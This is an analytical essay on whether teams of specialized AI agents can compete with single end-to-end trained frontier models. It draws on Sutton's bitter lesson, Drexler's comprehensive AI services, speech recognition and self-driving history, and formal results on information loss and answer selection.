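# Can Systems of Specialized AI Agents Compete with End-to-End Trained Frontier Models?

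## What is being compared and why it matters for AI safety

Developers can build a highly capable AI system by training one large model to do everything or by connecting many separately built systems that divide the work. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are large general models, and the strongest such models at any time are called frontier models. Whether a group of connected specialists can match a frontier model is mostly a question of engineering and cost. It also matters for AI safety because some researchers expect, and some would prefer, general AI capability to come from many limited systems working together.

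Suppose a bank wants a report on a company that plans to merge with a rival. It could give the job to a single frontier model. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its context is the text it can take into account at one time. To turn the model into an agent, a programmer runs it in a loop where the model chooses an action, such as a web search, the result is added to the context, and the model chooses again. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and control flow. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025), a study from Google and MIT, traced an agent of this kind on a finance task. The agent searched the web for merger news, then searched company filings, and then spent its third to seventh turns following one lead after another without researching the topic broadly enough.

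The bank could also give the job to a team of agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes such a team. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and divides it up. Agent B searches for market news and filings. Agent C, which specializes in parsing documents, extracts revenue and net income from what B found, and agent D runs code on those figures to look for trends. Agent A then writes the summary. The paper concludes that the team can do financial analysis, although none of its members can do it alone.

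That conclusion depends on how the example assigns the tools. A single agent with a search engine, a document parser and a code interpreter could also attempt the whole report, and might do it better or worse. The team of agents that Kim and colleagues traced also divided the work by subject rather than by skill. One agent covered regulation and news, another the filings, and a third the effects on operations, while an orchestrator combined their findings. The three subject agents could all be copies of the same model.

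### Contexts, training and ownership

A "team of specialists" can mean several things, and people who argue about whether teams beat single models are often arguing about different kinds of team. Teams differ in how many contexts they have while they run, whether their developers trained the parts together, and how many organizations own the parts.

Kim and colleagues define the two kinds of system by their contexts. In a single-agent system, one model instance controls one sequential loop, even if it uses many tools or repeatedly checks its own work. A multi-agent system has several model instances, each with its own context, which exchange messages or results. The difference matters because a single agent can draw on everything it has read, up to the limit of its context, while an orchestrator in a multi-agent system gets only what its workers pass on. If the agent reading the filings leaves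 an odd footnote out of its summary, the agent writing the report will never see it. Kim and colleagues call this drawback of compressing knowledge into messages a coordination tax. The advantage of using several agents is that they can explore in parallel, and no single context has to hold all the material.

Systems also differ in how they are trained. In end-to-end training, a developer adjusts the whole system together based on the final outcome. For the bank's team, that would mean changing the search agent, the parser and the orchestrator based on how good the finished report was. The alternative is to connect four existing agents without changing them. Functions can move from one arrangement to the other. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which combined choosing moves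 and evaluating positions in a single network.

The 2020 essay *AGIs as collectives* argues for joint training by comparing a human whose brain is twice as large with two ordinary humans collaborating. The first would be much more intelligent, because parts optimized together by one process fit together more efficiently. The essay also grants that such parts fit together rigidly, and that people can improve their rules for cooperating far more easily than they can improve their brains. The comparison is an intuition about people, not a measurement of AI systems, but it illustrates the disagreement well. Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods that exploit more computation eventually beat methods built on human design, also bears mainly on this contrast.

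Joint training can produce specialists inside what looks from outside like a single model. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands. The experts started with the same architecture and, during training, came to specialize in peculiar aspects of grammar and meaning that nobody had assigned to them.

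Ownership has more to do with commerce and law than with architecture. One company may own every agent in a team, or the agents may come from competing companies. But ownership does constrain training. A firm that rents models from two competing companies can write better instructions for them, but it can rarely retrain both together on its own results.

Four kinds of system fall in different places:

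| System | Contexts at run time | Training | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frontier model with tools | One | One model, trained as a whole | One |
| One laboratory's team of copies | Many | One model, copied; the laboratory may also train the copies to work as a team | One |
| Product that combines rival companies' models | Many | Worker models trained separately; sometimes a trained orchestrator on top | Several developers, one seller |
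| Open market of agents | Many | Separate | Many |

The third row describes a product that exists, *Sakana Fugu* from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Customers use it like a single model, sending a request to one address and getting one answer back. Fugu is itself a language model, which Sakana AI trained to decide when to answer alone and when to call on a pool of other models, including further instances of itself. This is learned orchestration, as opposed to hand-written rules. The company can swap the models in the pool, and customers with privacy requirements can exclude particular ones. Sakana AI said it also plans to add NVIDIA's open Nemotron models when it announced its collaboration with the chipmaker. Fugu sits between the poles on training because its orchestrator was trained to coordinate, but the worker models were ready-made and came from elsewhere.

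The open market is still mostly a projection. Tomašev and colleagues imagine agents that find each other through shared communication standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, and buy the skills they lack. Such a network might form without anyone planning it and have no central orchestrator.

An experiment that compares one model with a team of its own copies tests the effect of using several contexts instead of one. It provides little evidence about whether a mixed pool, whose worker models come from different developers and make different errors, would do better, and none about whether independent suppliers could stay in business. A good score for Fugu is evidence about combining rivals' models under a trained orchestrator, but it doesn't show that a market without one would do as well.

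### Three meanings of "competitive"

"Competitive" is equally ambiguous. It can mean the best score at a matched budget, where both systems are allowed the same amount of computation, usually counted in tokens. It can also mean the best score at any budget, or the lowest cost of reaching a required quality.

The invented figures below show how much these can differ. In this example, the bank tests a single frontier model and a team on many reports under three token limits, and measures the share of reports that its analysts accept. The frontier model costs $10 per million tokens. The team uses mostly smaller worker models and averages $3 per million.

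| Tokens per report | Single model: accepted | Single model: cost | Team: accepted | Team: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 70% | $2.00 | 62% | $0.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 78% | $10.00 | 76% | $3.00 |
| 5,000,000 | 79% | $50.00 | 85% | $15.00 |

At a matched budget of 200,000 or 1,000,000 tokens, the single model does better than the team. With no limit on spending, the team does better, with 85% of its reports accepted compared with 79% for the single model, because the team keeps improving after the single model has stopped. The cheapest choice depends on what share of reports the bank needs accepted. For 70%, the single model costs $2 and the team costs $3. For 75%, the single model costs $10 and the team still costs $3, and only the team can reach 80%.

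Each meaning suits a different question. A researcher who wants to know whether dividing the work helps in itself needs to give both systems the same computing budget, because otherwise the team of agents may win only by using more computation. A government worried about the most dangerous thing an AI system could do cares about the best score at any budget, since a determined user may spend a great deal. A company buying ten thousand reports a month cares about cost at a given quality.

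Even studies that match budgets match different quantities. Kim and colleagues equalized the maximum number of iterations by giving each agent in a team fewer and the single agent proportionally more. They also measured overhead, which ranged from 58% for agents that worked independently to 515% for teams with both an orchestrator and direct exchanges among workers. They equate this with 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's tokens at matched performance. The same team can therefore perform respectably on a fixed budget but need many more tokens than a single agent to reach a fixed quality. Token counts also leave out differences in price. In the invented table, a million of the team's tokens cost less than a third as much as a million of the frontier model's.

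### Why safety researchers ask

When Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, people often pictured superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler instead proposed comprehensive AI services, in which many systems would each perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a component, and other systems would coordinate them. The whole would become general because one of the services would be developing new ones. Drexler compares the services to tiles covering a floor. Each covers part of the space of possible tasks, and when a request falls into a gap, a development service makes a new tile.

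Drexler's argument draws on how people organize difficult work. No individual can do what a chemical company does, and the company gains little by merging the daily work of its chemists with that of its accountants. Drexler asked why anyone would expect a compelling advantage in training one undifferentiated system end to end on radically different tasks. Language models have since provided at least part of an answer, because a single model now translates, writes software and discusses balance sheets, and draws on much the same training for all of it. Drexler has kept the position, and a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, holds that systems with multiple components have become dominant and orchestration central. Such systems can be dominant even though single models are this general, because a component may itself be a general frontier model given a narrow job.

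Drexler's proposal does not fit neatly into the contrasts above. It allows end-to-end training inside a service. It also favors centralized learning, because a manufacturer that pools the experience of a million self-driving cars learns far faster than any one car could and spreads the cost over all of them. One large company could own the entire collection of services. But the proposal does require that bounded parts, combined, can do what a unified system can do at an acceptable cost, and Drexler acknowledges the criticism that building so many differentiated systems might be expensive.

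The patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues is more a forecast than a proposal. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to perform any task that humans can routinely perform, and hypothesize that this level of ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. Agents with different tools and scaffolds would pass each task to whichever agent does it best. The change could come gradually as skills accumulate, or suddenly, when someone adds a better orchestrator to an existing network. They suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a broad enough range of abilities. They also make an economic argument about cheap specialists, which depends on the cost of reaching a required quality rather than on the best score.

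The hypothesis depends on individual models staying uneven for long enough. As support, the paper cites evidence that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours, but the strongest models have since far exceeded that limit. Each such advance leaves less for a patchwork to add, unless the patchwork also improves by using the better models as parts. The hypothesis is also loose about who is competing, because the paper allows that the agents in a collective may be copies of one base model, which would make some patchworks hard to tell from a single laboratory's team.

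Whether such systems can compete matters a great deal for safety. Someone might conclude that the world would do better with many bounded systems than with a few very general ones. If the bounded systems match the general ones in capability and cost, developers may choose them even without sharing that view. If they fall short, developers who prefer them must accept less capability or pay more, and they will fall behind rivals who don't share the preference unless a law or an agreement binds those rivals too. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) argues for the multi-agent route but acknowledges that no theoretical proof shows it to be superior overall to a single model.

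If systems of specialized agents can compete with frontier models, they pose a different safety problem. Tomašev and colleagues point out that most methods for aligning AI with human intentions, including training on human feedback and monitoring a model's written reasoning, were developed for a single powerful system. If general capability first arises among agents that different companies built and tested separately, each company could examine its own agent thoroughly and still miss that capability.

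## The argument from AI history: the bitter lesson applied to teams of agents

The usual case against connecting specialized agents rests on the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of that research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. The essay predates agents built on language models, but developers often cite it when arguing about such agents.

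### Sutton's argument

The price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, so anyone who waits a little longer than a typical research project will have far more of it. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount were fixed. If it were, putting human knowledge into a program would be one of the only ways to improve it, so that is what they do.

Sutton then observes that researchers have often built their own knowledge into their programs. He says this always helps in the short term, but in the long run the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even hinders progress. The breakthrough eventually comes, he argues, from the opposite approach, which uses more and more computation for search (trying out many possibilities) and for learning. Researchers can in principle pursue both, but each takes time away from the other, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways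 that make it harder to scale up.

The evidence comes from four fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs. Computer Go followed the same course 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. Speech recognition and computer vision moved from hand-made descriptions of sounds and edges to networks that learn from many examples.

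Sutton generalizes from cases he chose, and the essay gives no measurements for them. It also doesn't say how long the long run is, and it took 20 years longer in Go than in chess. A company that has to sell something this year may care more about the short-term benefit, which Sutton acknowledges.

Sutton's essay does not discuss whether an AI system should itself consist of several agents, though one phrase is easy to misread that way. The essay lists "multiple agents", along with space, objects and symmetries, among the things that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about. Sutton is objecting to building a simple picture of the world into a program, and other agents are part of that world.

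### From hand-built knowledge to hand-built teams

Sutton's argument still extends naturally to agents. In the bank's team that writes the merger report, a person chose to use a searcher, a document parser and an agent that runs code, in that order. Those choices rest on a theory of how analysts work. If Sutton is right, building in that theory will help a weak model stay on task but hold back a strong one, which might detect halfway through the filings that it needs another search.

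Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, has made the much stronger claim that, in the limit, several agents have "zero alpha" over one agent on any task. (Alpha is a finance term for a return above the market's.) On this view, a multi-agent framework is an awkward attempt to write by hand what gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in training, could build better into a single agent. The claim still allows a team to beat a single agent by using more computation.

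The part about the limit is plausible because a single agent with unlimited context and time could play each team member in turn, and so do anything the team could, given the same information and tools. A related result in information theory, the data processing inequality, implies that passing a message along can never add information about its source. This reasoning shows that a team has no advantage in the limit, but not that it has a disadvantage, since a team with unlimited resources could let one member do all the work. To reach a verdict on today's frameworks, Yudkowsky must also assume that training will find the single-agent solution sooner or more cheaply than engineers can build the team.

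Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that many claims that are true in the limit are false in practice, including this one. He accepted a weaker version, that a unified solution makes more sense the better the agents are relative to the task. But people ask for harder things as models improve, so teams could become unnecessary for one task after another and still be useful for the hardest tasks models can do.

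In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown described a design that a better model made obsolete. Before there were reasoning models, which work through a long chain of thought before they answer, engineers put a lot of effort into systems that called models such as GPT-4o many times to get similar behavior. Then developers could simply give the question to a reasoning model, and the elaborate system in many ways made the result worse. Brown expected the same to happen to the scaffolds that people were building on top of reasoning models and to routers, which choose the model that should handle a request, but was less sure about routers and allowed that there might be reasons to route between different companies' models.

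Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, describes a trade-off. *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model* quotes him as saying that engineers can extend a model's ability by "maybe 10-20%" in some domain or wait for the next model. In the same interview, transcribed in Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, he said that no part of Claude Code had been around six months earlier. This is evidence that particular scaffolds don't last, but weaker evidence that scaffolds are worthless, because Anthropic kept writing new ones.

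In October 2025, Raykar's *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age* applied the lesson to programmers who fill a folder with roles such as planner, user-story writer and code reviewer. Raykar argued that strong models do better with an objective, some tools and an environment where they can check whether they have succeeded. Raykar saw a sign that developers were moving this way in OpenAI's Codex programming tool, whose instructions shrank from about 300 lines to about 100 when a new model arrived. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* describes a later case. Cherny asked Claude to rewrite a desktop application in another programming language and left the method to the model, but told it to run both versions, compare them pixel by pixel and continue until they matched. Claude was still working after 15 days with no custom scaffolding.

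Not all of these practitioners want a single context, however. Raykar advised developers to keep subagents, which are fresh instances that take over part of a job, because training had not extended context windows as reliably as it had improved other abilities. Willison (2026) reported in March that context limits had grown little in two years and generally topped out at around a million tokens, and that benchmarks often showed better results below 200,000.

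A January 2026 essay by the pseudonymous developer voooooogel makes much the same distinction. According to *Ingest*, a note that summarizes and criticizes it, the essay predicts that fixed hierarchies of roles will disappear as models improve, but that parallel contexts will survive because several short contexts are more efficient than one long one. A standard language model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so ten contexts of 100,000 tokens need about a tenth as many comparisons as one context of a million. The essay also expects agents to fork into copies that start with everything their parent has read, which would avoid the loss of information that occurs when an orchestrator briefs a worker in a short message. *Ingest* objects that greater efficiency doesn't ensure that the divided work comes out right. It adds that some fixed roles may provide coordination that even strong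 models need, and that the prediction can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline.

### Earlier objections to modular AI

Drexler's proposal for AI services raised similar worries about competitiveness. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while less powerful ones are harder to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

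Ngo's example was writing the comments themselves, which required an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and reading, and it kept changing as Ngo wrote. Ngo could not see how one service could have that understanding while another wrote the comments. The objection was to requiring that humans specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it connects to the others, because people don't know what the best cognitive structures look like. Ngo explicitly did not object to modules as such. Humans, Ngo also noted, use mostly the same faculties for very different jobs. If many services need the same faculties, it is probably more efficient to build them once, in one system that also learns new tasks quickly.

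Gwern's objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is about a different contrast, between tool AIs, which give answers for people to act on, and agent AIs, which act on their own. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the rest can make it more than twice as fast, so competition creates pressure to remove the human. Agents should also become more intelligent than tools, because their actions can include choosing which data to learn from and how long to compute. An agent can also match any tool, because it can always decline to act.

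A team of agents can be as autonomous as a single agent, so Gwern's conclusion does not count against teams. The point about delay partly applies to teams, since slow handoffs between agents also limit the team's speed. But the last step can favor combined systems, because a model that can choose whether to call other models can still do anything it could do alone. It does worse only if it chooses badly or if choosing uses too many resources.

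Drexler had doubts about training one system end to end for everything, partly because he worried that skills learned within one application would be too narrow. A self-driving car that learns only from roads will rarely see a child chase a ball. Children do this often in playgrounds, so the car would benefit from a model of human behavior developed elsewhere. Such components could be distinct and still be deeply integrated.

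Drexler was right that a skill should draw on experience from outside its own application. So far, though, contrary to his prediction, that experience has been combined in a single general model trained to predict text. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a retrospective written more than four years after the report, illustrates the economics with invented numbers. In its example, automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while training one general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. Automating ten tasks would then cost $10 trillion from scratch, or about $1 trillion with the general model.

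The same retrospective predicts that specialization will return when models are deployed, because a small specialist is cheaper to run. Translation, for example, needs a much smaller model than a chief executive's work does. In the comments on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, one reader countered that three big laboratories with three big models looked nothing like Drexler's modular world. The author replied that human assistants are general too, and people still divide their labor. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* claims that compound systems have become dominant, and cites a February 2024 article from Berkeley researchers as support. That article appeared some months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it can't show whether compound designs kept their lead afterwards.

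### Speech recognition

Sutton's speech recognition example is the most relevant to this question, because it involved a contest in which one of the systems was a team of specialists. In a project that ended in 1976, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded several groups to build programs that could understand spoken sentences. Hearsay-II, from Carnegie Mellon University, had separate modules for sounds, syllables, words and grammar that shared their guesses on a "blackboard". Harpy, also from Carnegie Mellon, compiled its knowledge of grammar and pronunciation into one network and searched it for the path that best fit the recording. With a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, Harpy understood about 95% of test sentences and Hearsay-II about 90%.

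That margin is modest. The comparison favors one joint search over coordinated specialists, but it doesn't show that learning beats human knowledge, because much of Harpy's knowledge was also handmade. Statistical models trained on recordings became standard in the following decade.

Even then the typical recognizer remained a pipeline. An acoustic model related the recording to speech sounds, a dictionary related sounds to words, and a language model estimated which word sequences were likely. Engineers built or trained these parts separately. An end-to-end recognizer converts audio to text with one network, trained as a whole. In 2015 Google researchers tested one, called Listen, Attend and Spell, on voice searches. At best it got 10.3% of words wrong, compared with 8.0% for a conventional system. At the end of 2017 a Google team reported 5.6% for a newer version and 6.7% for the conventional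 system. The newer version had been trained on about six times as much speech as the 2015 one, and the team had also improved the method in several ways. In 2019 Google put an end-to-end recognizer on its phones.

Voice assistants went through the same change at the level of whole models. ChatGPT's original voice mode chained together a model that turned speech into text, a language model that wrote a reply, and a third model that read it aloud. The language model received only the transcript, which left out the speaker's tone and any background noise. OpenAI's GPT-4o, announced in May 2024, handled all three steps in one network and cut the average delay from 5.4 seconds with GPT-4 to about a third of a second.

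In 2026, end-to-end speech recognition is standard, and many general models take audio directly. Some companies still build voice agents as chains of three models, because they can log and check the text between stages and replace one model without changing the others. The history strongly supports joint training over separate training when there is plenty of data and one organization can train the whole system. It doesn't show whether several contexts work better than one, because none of these recognizers was a team of language models.

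### Self-driving cars

End-to-end driving started early but took much longer. In 1989 ALVINN, a small neural network from Carnegie Mellon, steered a vehicle directly from camera and range-finder input. But Stanley, the Stanford car that won DARPA's 132-mile desert race in 2005, used separate modules to perceive the terrain, plan a path and control the vehicle, and the industry mostly followed that pattern. In 2016 NVIDIA returned to the end-to-end approach, training a network on about 72 hours of driving to turn camera images into steering commands. On a typical test drive the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. This was impressive for so little data, but not nearly good enough to remove the driver.

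In version 12 of its driving software, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with neural networks trained end to end on video. It opened a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has kept more structure. In October 2024 its researchers presented EMMA, an end-to-end driving model built on Google's Gemini. They reported strong results on planning benchmarks, but also several limitations: EMMA could process only a few video frames, did not use laser or radar sensors, and needed a lot of computation. In the design Waymo described in December 2025, the components exchange learned signals so that Waymo can train them together, but the system also produces representations that people can read, such as objects and road layouts, and a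 separate layer checks the planned path.

In early 2026 the mixed design was ahead in driverless service. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week that February. In 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, it counted about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from human drivers in the same places. Tesla's driverless service was far smaller, and Tesla owners still had to supervise their own cars. The two companies also differ in sensors, maps and where they operate, so the comparison isn't a clean test of architecture.

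Driving took much longer than speech to move toward joint training. A speech recognizer that gets one word in twenty wrong is still useful, and each transcribed recording is a training example. A driverless car has to handle events that occur once in millions of miles, so there are few examples to learn from, and engineers need to find out which part failed. These conditions favor readable boundaries between parts, and the bank might want them too if a regulator could ask where a figure came from. Ngo's point about interfaces is only partly right, since Waymo added learned connections but kept human-readable ones alongside them. Still, even this mixed design moved toward joint training, and one company owned all the parts, so it gives little reason to expect that a competitive system can be assembled from parts that different firms trained separately.

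### Is the problem hand design or having many agents?

The obvious reply to Yudkowsky is that Sutton argued against hand design, and a group of agents need not be hand-designed. In the Latent Space interview, Brown predicted the end of scaffolds but also described OpenAI's work on multi-agent systems. Brown criticized many earlier approaches in that field as too heuristic and not in the spirit of the bitter lesson. Brown drew an analogy to civilization, saying that people today achieve far more than anatomically identical cavemen because billions of humans have cooperated and competed over thousands of years.

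In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) added a technical reason. Each step in a chain of thought depends on the one before, so time eventually becomes the bottleneck however much computation is available. Parallel methods are faster but waste more computation. Taking the most common of many answers raised the Minerva model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gain leveled off before 100 samples. Agents might use parallel computation better if they divide a problem than if each attempts all of it. Brown expects billions of agents that share knowledge and specialize, and the lecture ends with Sutton's lesson.

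Models can also learn to coordinate, as Sakana AI's Fugu did. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) forecasts that trained setups will replace those based on elaborate prompts. If more training improves coordination, such a system benefits from computation in the way Sutton recommends.

I find this reply convincing as a reading of Sutton, but it helps some teams of agents much more than others. A laboratory that owns every agent can train them all on the final result. If an orchestrator directs rival companies' models, those models stay fixed while an integrated competitor improves all its parts together. An open market of agents has even less that can be trained jointly. The reply therefore defends multi-agent systems better than it defends the distributed path, in which many separate owners supply the parts.

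### What the argument predicts

Everyone in this dispute should expect the benefit of hand-written roles to shrink on any given task as models improve. If it stays the same over several generations of models, the analogy with chess and speech is wrong. The two readings of Sutton differ on other measurements:

| Measurement | If only hand design is the problem | If having many agents is also the problem |
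|---|---|---|
| Trained team against a single agent, at a matched budget | The team keeps an advantage on long or urgent tasks | The advantage disappears as contexts grow and models improve |
| How often a trained orchestrator calls other models when it could answer alone | Often, even after much more training | Less and less |
| Mixed pool against its best member | The pool stays ahead while its members make different errors | The lead shrinks with each generation |

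These tests need tasks that are still hard. When a single model already scores 95%, a team can add at most five points, so a shrinking benefit would mostly reflect the benchmark's ceiling. The tests also need to use the same tasks over time. A developer who gives the team harder tasks with each new model may see the same benefit every year, even if single agents have caught up with teams on all the old tasks.

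## What formal results say about when a team can beat one model

Yudkowsky's claim that several agents offer no advantage over one in the limit has a formal counterpart. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) proves that an ideal reader of the full context is wrong no more often than an ideal reader of messages derived from it. Other theorems favor teams, but the results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how well one agent uses a long context, how much information messages lose, and how often agents make the same mistakes.

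### The data processing argument

In the proof, Y is the correct answer, and C is everything in the single agent's context, including the question, the documents and its reasoning so far. M is the messages that agents in a team pass on, and M = g(C) means that some procedure g produces them from C. The procedure may involve chance, as when a model samples its words.

Mutual information, written I(Y;C), measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y on average. By the data processing inequality, I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M) whenever M depends on Y only through C. For error rates, Tran and Kiela define P(X) as the lowest error rate any decision rule can achieve from X alone, and show that P(C) ≤ P(M). Someone who sees C can run g to produce the same messages, then apply the best rule for M and err exactly as often as someone who sees only M. The best rule for C does at least as well as this, so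 P(C) can't be higher than P(M).

Suppose the bank wants to know whether the merger would breach a condition of an existing loan. An ideal reader of the filings could reach any conclusion that an orchestrator could reach from a two-page summary of them, because the reader could write the same summary and reason from it.

The same inequality applies to discussions. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) treats a debate among agents as a chain in which each round uses only the output of the previous round. Information about the original evidence then can't increase from one round to the next unless an agent goes back to the evidence.

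The theorem shows that messages can lose information but not how much they lose in practice, which can be a lot. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* tested 15 models on 65 puzzles whose solution required pooling clues. A single model with all the clues answered correctly 81% of the time. When the clues were split among several agents who had to talk to each other, accuracy fell to 30%, because the agents kept repeating what they all already knew. Asking each agent to bring up new facts and challenge the leading guess closed much of the gap, so poor conversation accounts for much of the loss.

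### When a long context makes one agent worse

Real models use long contexts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela extend their argument to allow for this. They suppose that the single agent sees a degraded version of C, where a number α sets the severity and α = 0 means no degradation. Degradation might delete words, mask them, replace them with random ones or add distracting sentences. If further degrading the milder version can produce the more severe one, the imitation argument applies again, and the lowest achievable error rate cannot fall as α grows.

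C is still at least as informative as M, but the inequality no longer determines whether the degraded context is. A team whose messages preserve the key facts can beat a single agent that has lost track of them, and in Tran and Kiela's experiments a team did better under some kinds of heavy corruption. *PACE* (2026) also limits the bound to cases where the total reasoning budget is constant and a longer context doesn't make the single agent reason worse.

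This extension shows that the order can reverse but not when it will, because α is set from outside the model and doesn't depend on the length of the job. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) fills this gap with a model in which every step adds text to the context and makes an error at the next step more likely. A fresh agent starts with a short context, but each handoff loses some information.

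Their invented example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a handoff summary takes 300. A fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps, while the failure rate of an agent working alone reaches 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the 100th. If a new agent takes over after every transaction, the chain of agents wins once the number of steps exceeds

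2(h + λs) / (λk)

Here h is the loss at each handoff (0.02, or roughly a 2% chance of failure), λ is the extra loss per token of context (0.000005), s is the length of the summary and k is the number of tokens that each step adds. The result is 21.5, so one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions and the chain should handle longer ones. On long ledgers, the chain does best when each agent handles four or five transactions rather than just one. If λ is zero, a longer context does no harm and the chain never beats the single agent, which matches Tran and Kiela's result.

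Anchan and Sen also tested the model on a real ledger task. They measured how one language model's accuracy fell as its context grew and how much it lost at handoffs, and predicted from those measurements alone that splitting the work would help from about 10 steps. The split system won at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test tasks shorter than 20 steps, so they didn't observe the predicted crossover.

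This is evidence for using several contexts, but it is weak evidence for using several agents and no evidence for using different models. Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent that periodically replaces its context with a summary gets the same benefit and has the same drawback.

### What the inequality leaves out

P(C) is the error rate of a predictor that can carry out any computation. If a mathematics problem has one answer and the problem statement determines it, P(C) is zero however hard the problem is, so the theorem shows only that the team's error rate is at least zero. Because the predictor's computation is unlimited, the proof can't account for a token budget, although Tran and Kiela present it as an argument about equal budgets.

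*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) illustrates the difference between having information and being able to use it with a list that contains a single 1 and is otherwise all zeros. The list completely determines where the 1 is, but a reader who has time to check only ten of its 1,000 positions will find it 1% of the time. The paper concludes that the inequality is "a foundational starting point, not a method-selection theorem".

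*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) divides a planner's risk of failure into the lowest risk possible with its current information and the excess risk from using that information badly. A second agent that only reviews the plan can reduce the excess. Fetching a record that nobody has read can also reduce the minimum. The data processing inequality applies only to the minimum, and a real model may have a lot of excess risk, so a reviewer with no new information can still be worth adding.

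The inequality also requires that the messages depend on the answer only through C. This condition fails if a worker has a tool or private database that the single agent lacks. It can also fail if the worker is a different model, because a model trained on more Danish company law has facts in its weights that are not in the context. The theorem would hold again if the ideal predictor knew both models' weights, but no customer can buy such a predictor.

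The theorem therefore applies most directly to a laboratory's team of copies of one model that all read the same documents. It has little bearing on a pool of different models such as Sakana AI's Fugu, and even less on a market where suppliers compete by holding data that others don't have.

### Choosing between two models' answers

A mixed pool can do better than its best member if the members solve different tasks and something can tell which answer to trust. Suppose model A solves 70 of 100 tasks, model B solves 66, and both solve 56:

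| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 56 | 14 |
| A wrong | 10 | 20 |

A perfect selector would score 80, ten more than A alone. The choice matters only on the 24 tasks that exactly one model solves. Always choosing A gets 14 of those right, so a selector has to get more than 14 (58%) right to beat A alone. A coin flip would get 12 right on average, for a total of 68. A selector that is right three times out of four would score 74, gaining only four of the possible ten points.

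Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, give a general formula for this threshold. They score selectors from 0 (random choice) to 1 (perfect choice), and a diverse team beats its best member when the selector's score exceeds

(best member − average member) / (perfect selector − average member)

In the example this is (70 − 68) / (80 − 68), or one-sixth. One-sixth of the way from 50% to 100% is 58%, as before.

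The overlap between the tasks the models solve matters as much as their scores. If A and B still solved 70 and 66 tasks but their errors were independent, they would have about 46 solved tasks in common, and a perfect selector would score 90. To beat A, the selector would need to be right on only about 55% of the tasks that just one model solved. If B solved nothing that A missed, no selector could beat A.

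Even two systems built from one model can differ enough to make selecting between their answers worthwhile. Tran and Kiela's error counts cover 1,175 questions that they gave to a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent and to a sequential team of the same model. The single agent answered 389 correctly, the team 337, and both 265. A perfect selector would have reached 461, but to beat the single agent, a selector would have had to choose correctly on more than 63% of the 196 questions where only one system was right. Maryanskyy and colleagues assume that selecting between copies of one model gains almost nothing. That may hold for open-ended writing, where their independent judges called every comparison between the copies a tie, but judging by these counts, it doesn't seem to hold for questions with exact answers.

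Maryanskyy and colleagues tested teams of models on 42 tasks. When a judge picked the best answer from a team of different models, its choices had a win rate of 81% against a single model's answers, compared with 51% for a team of copies of one model. When another model blended the different models' answers into one, as in the mixture-of-agents method, the win rate was only 18%. They then had the outputs graded by judges that had taken no part in the selection. The ranking stayed the same, but win rates shrank by 53–67%, so judges favoring their own choices probably inflated the original figures a lot.

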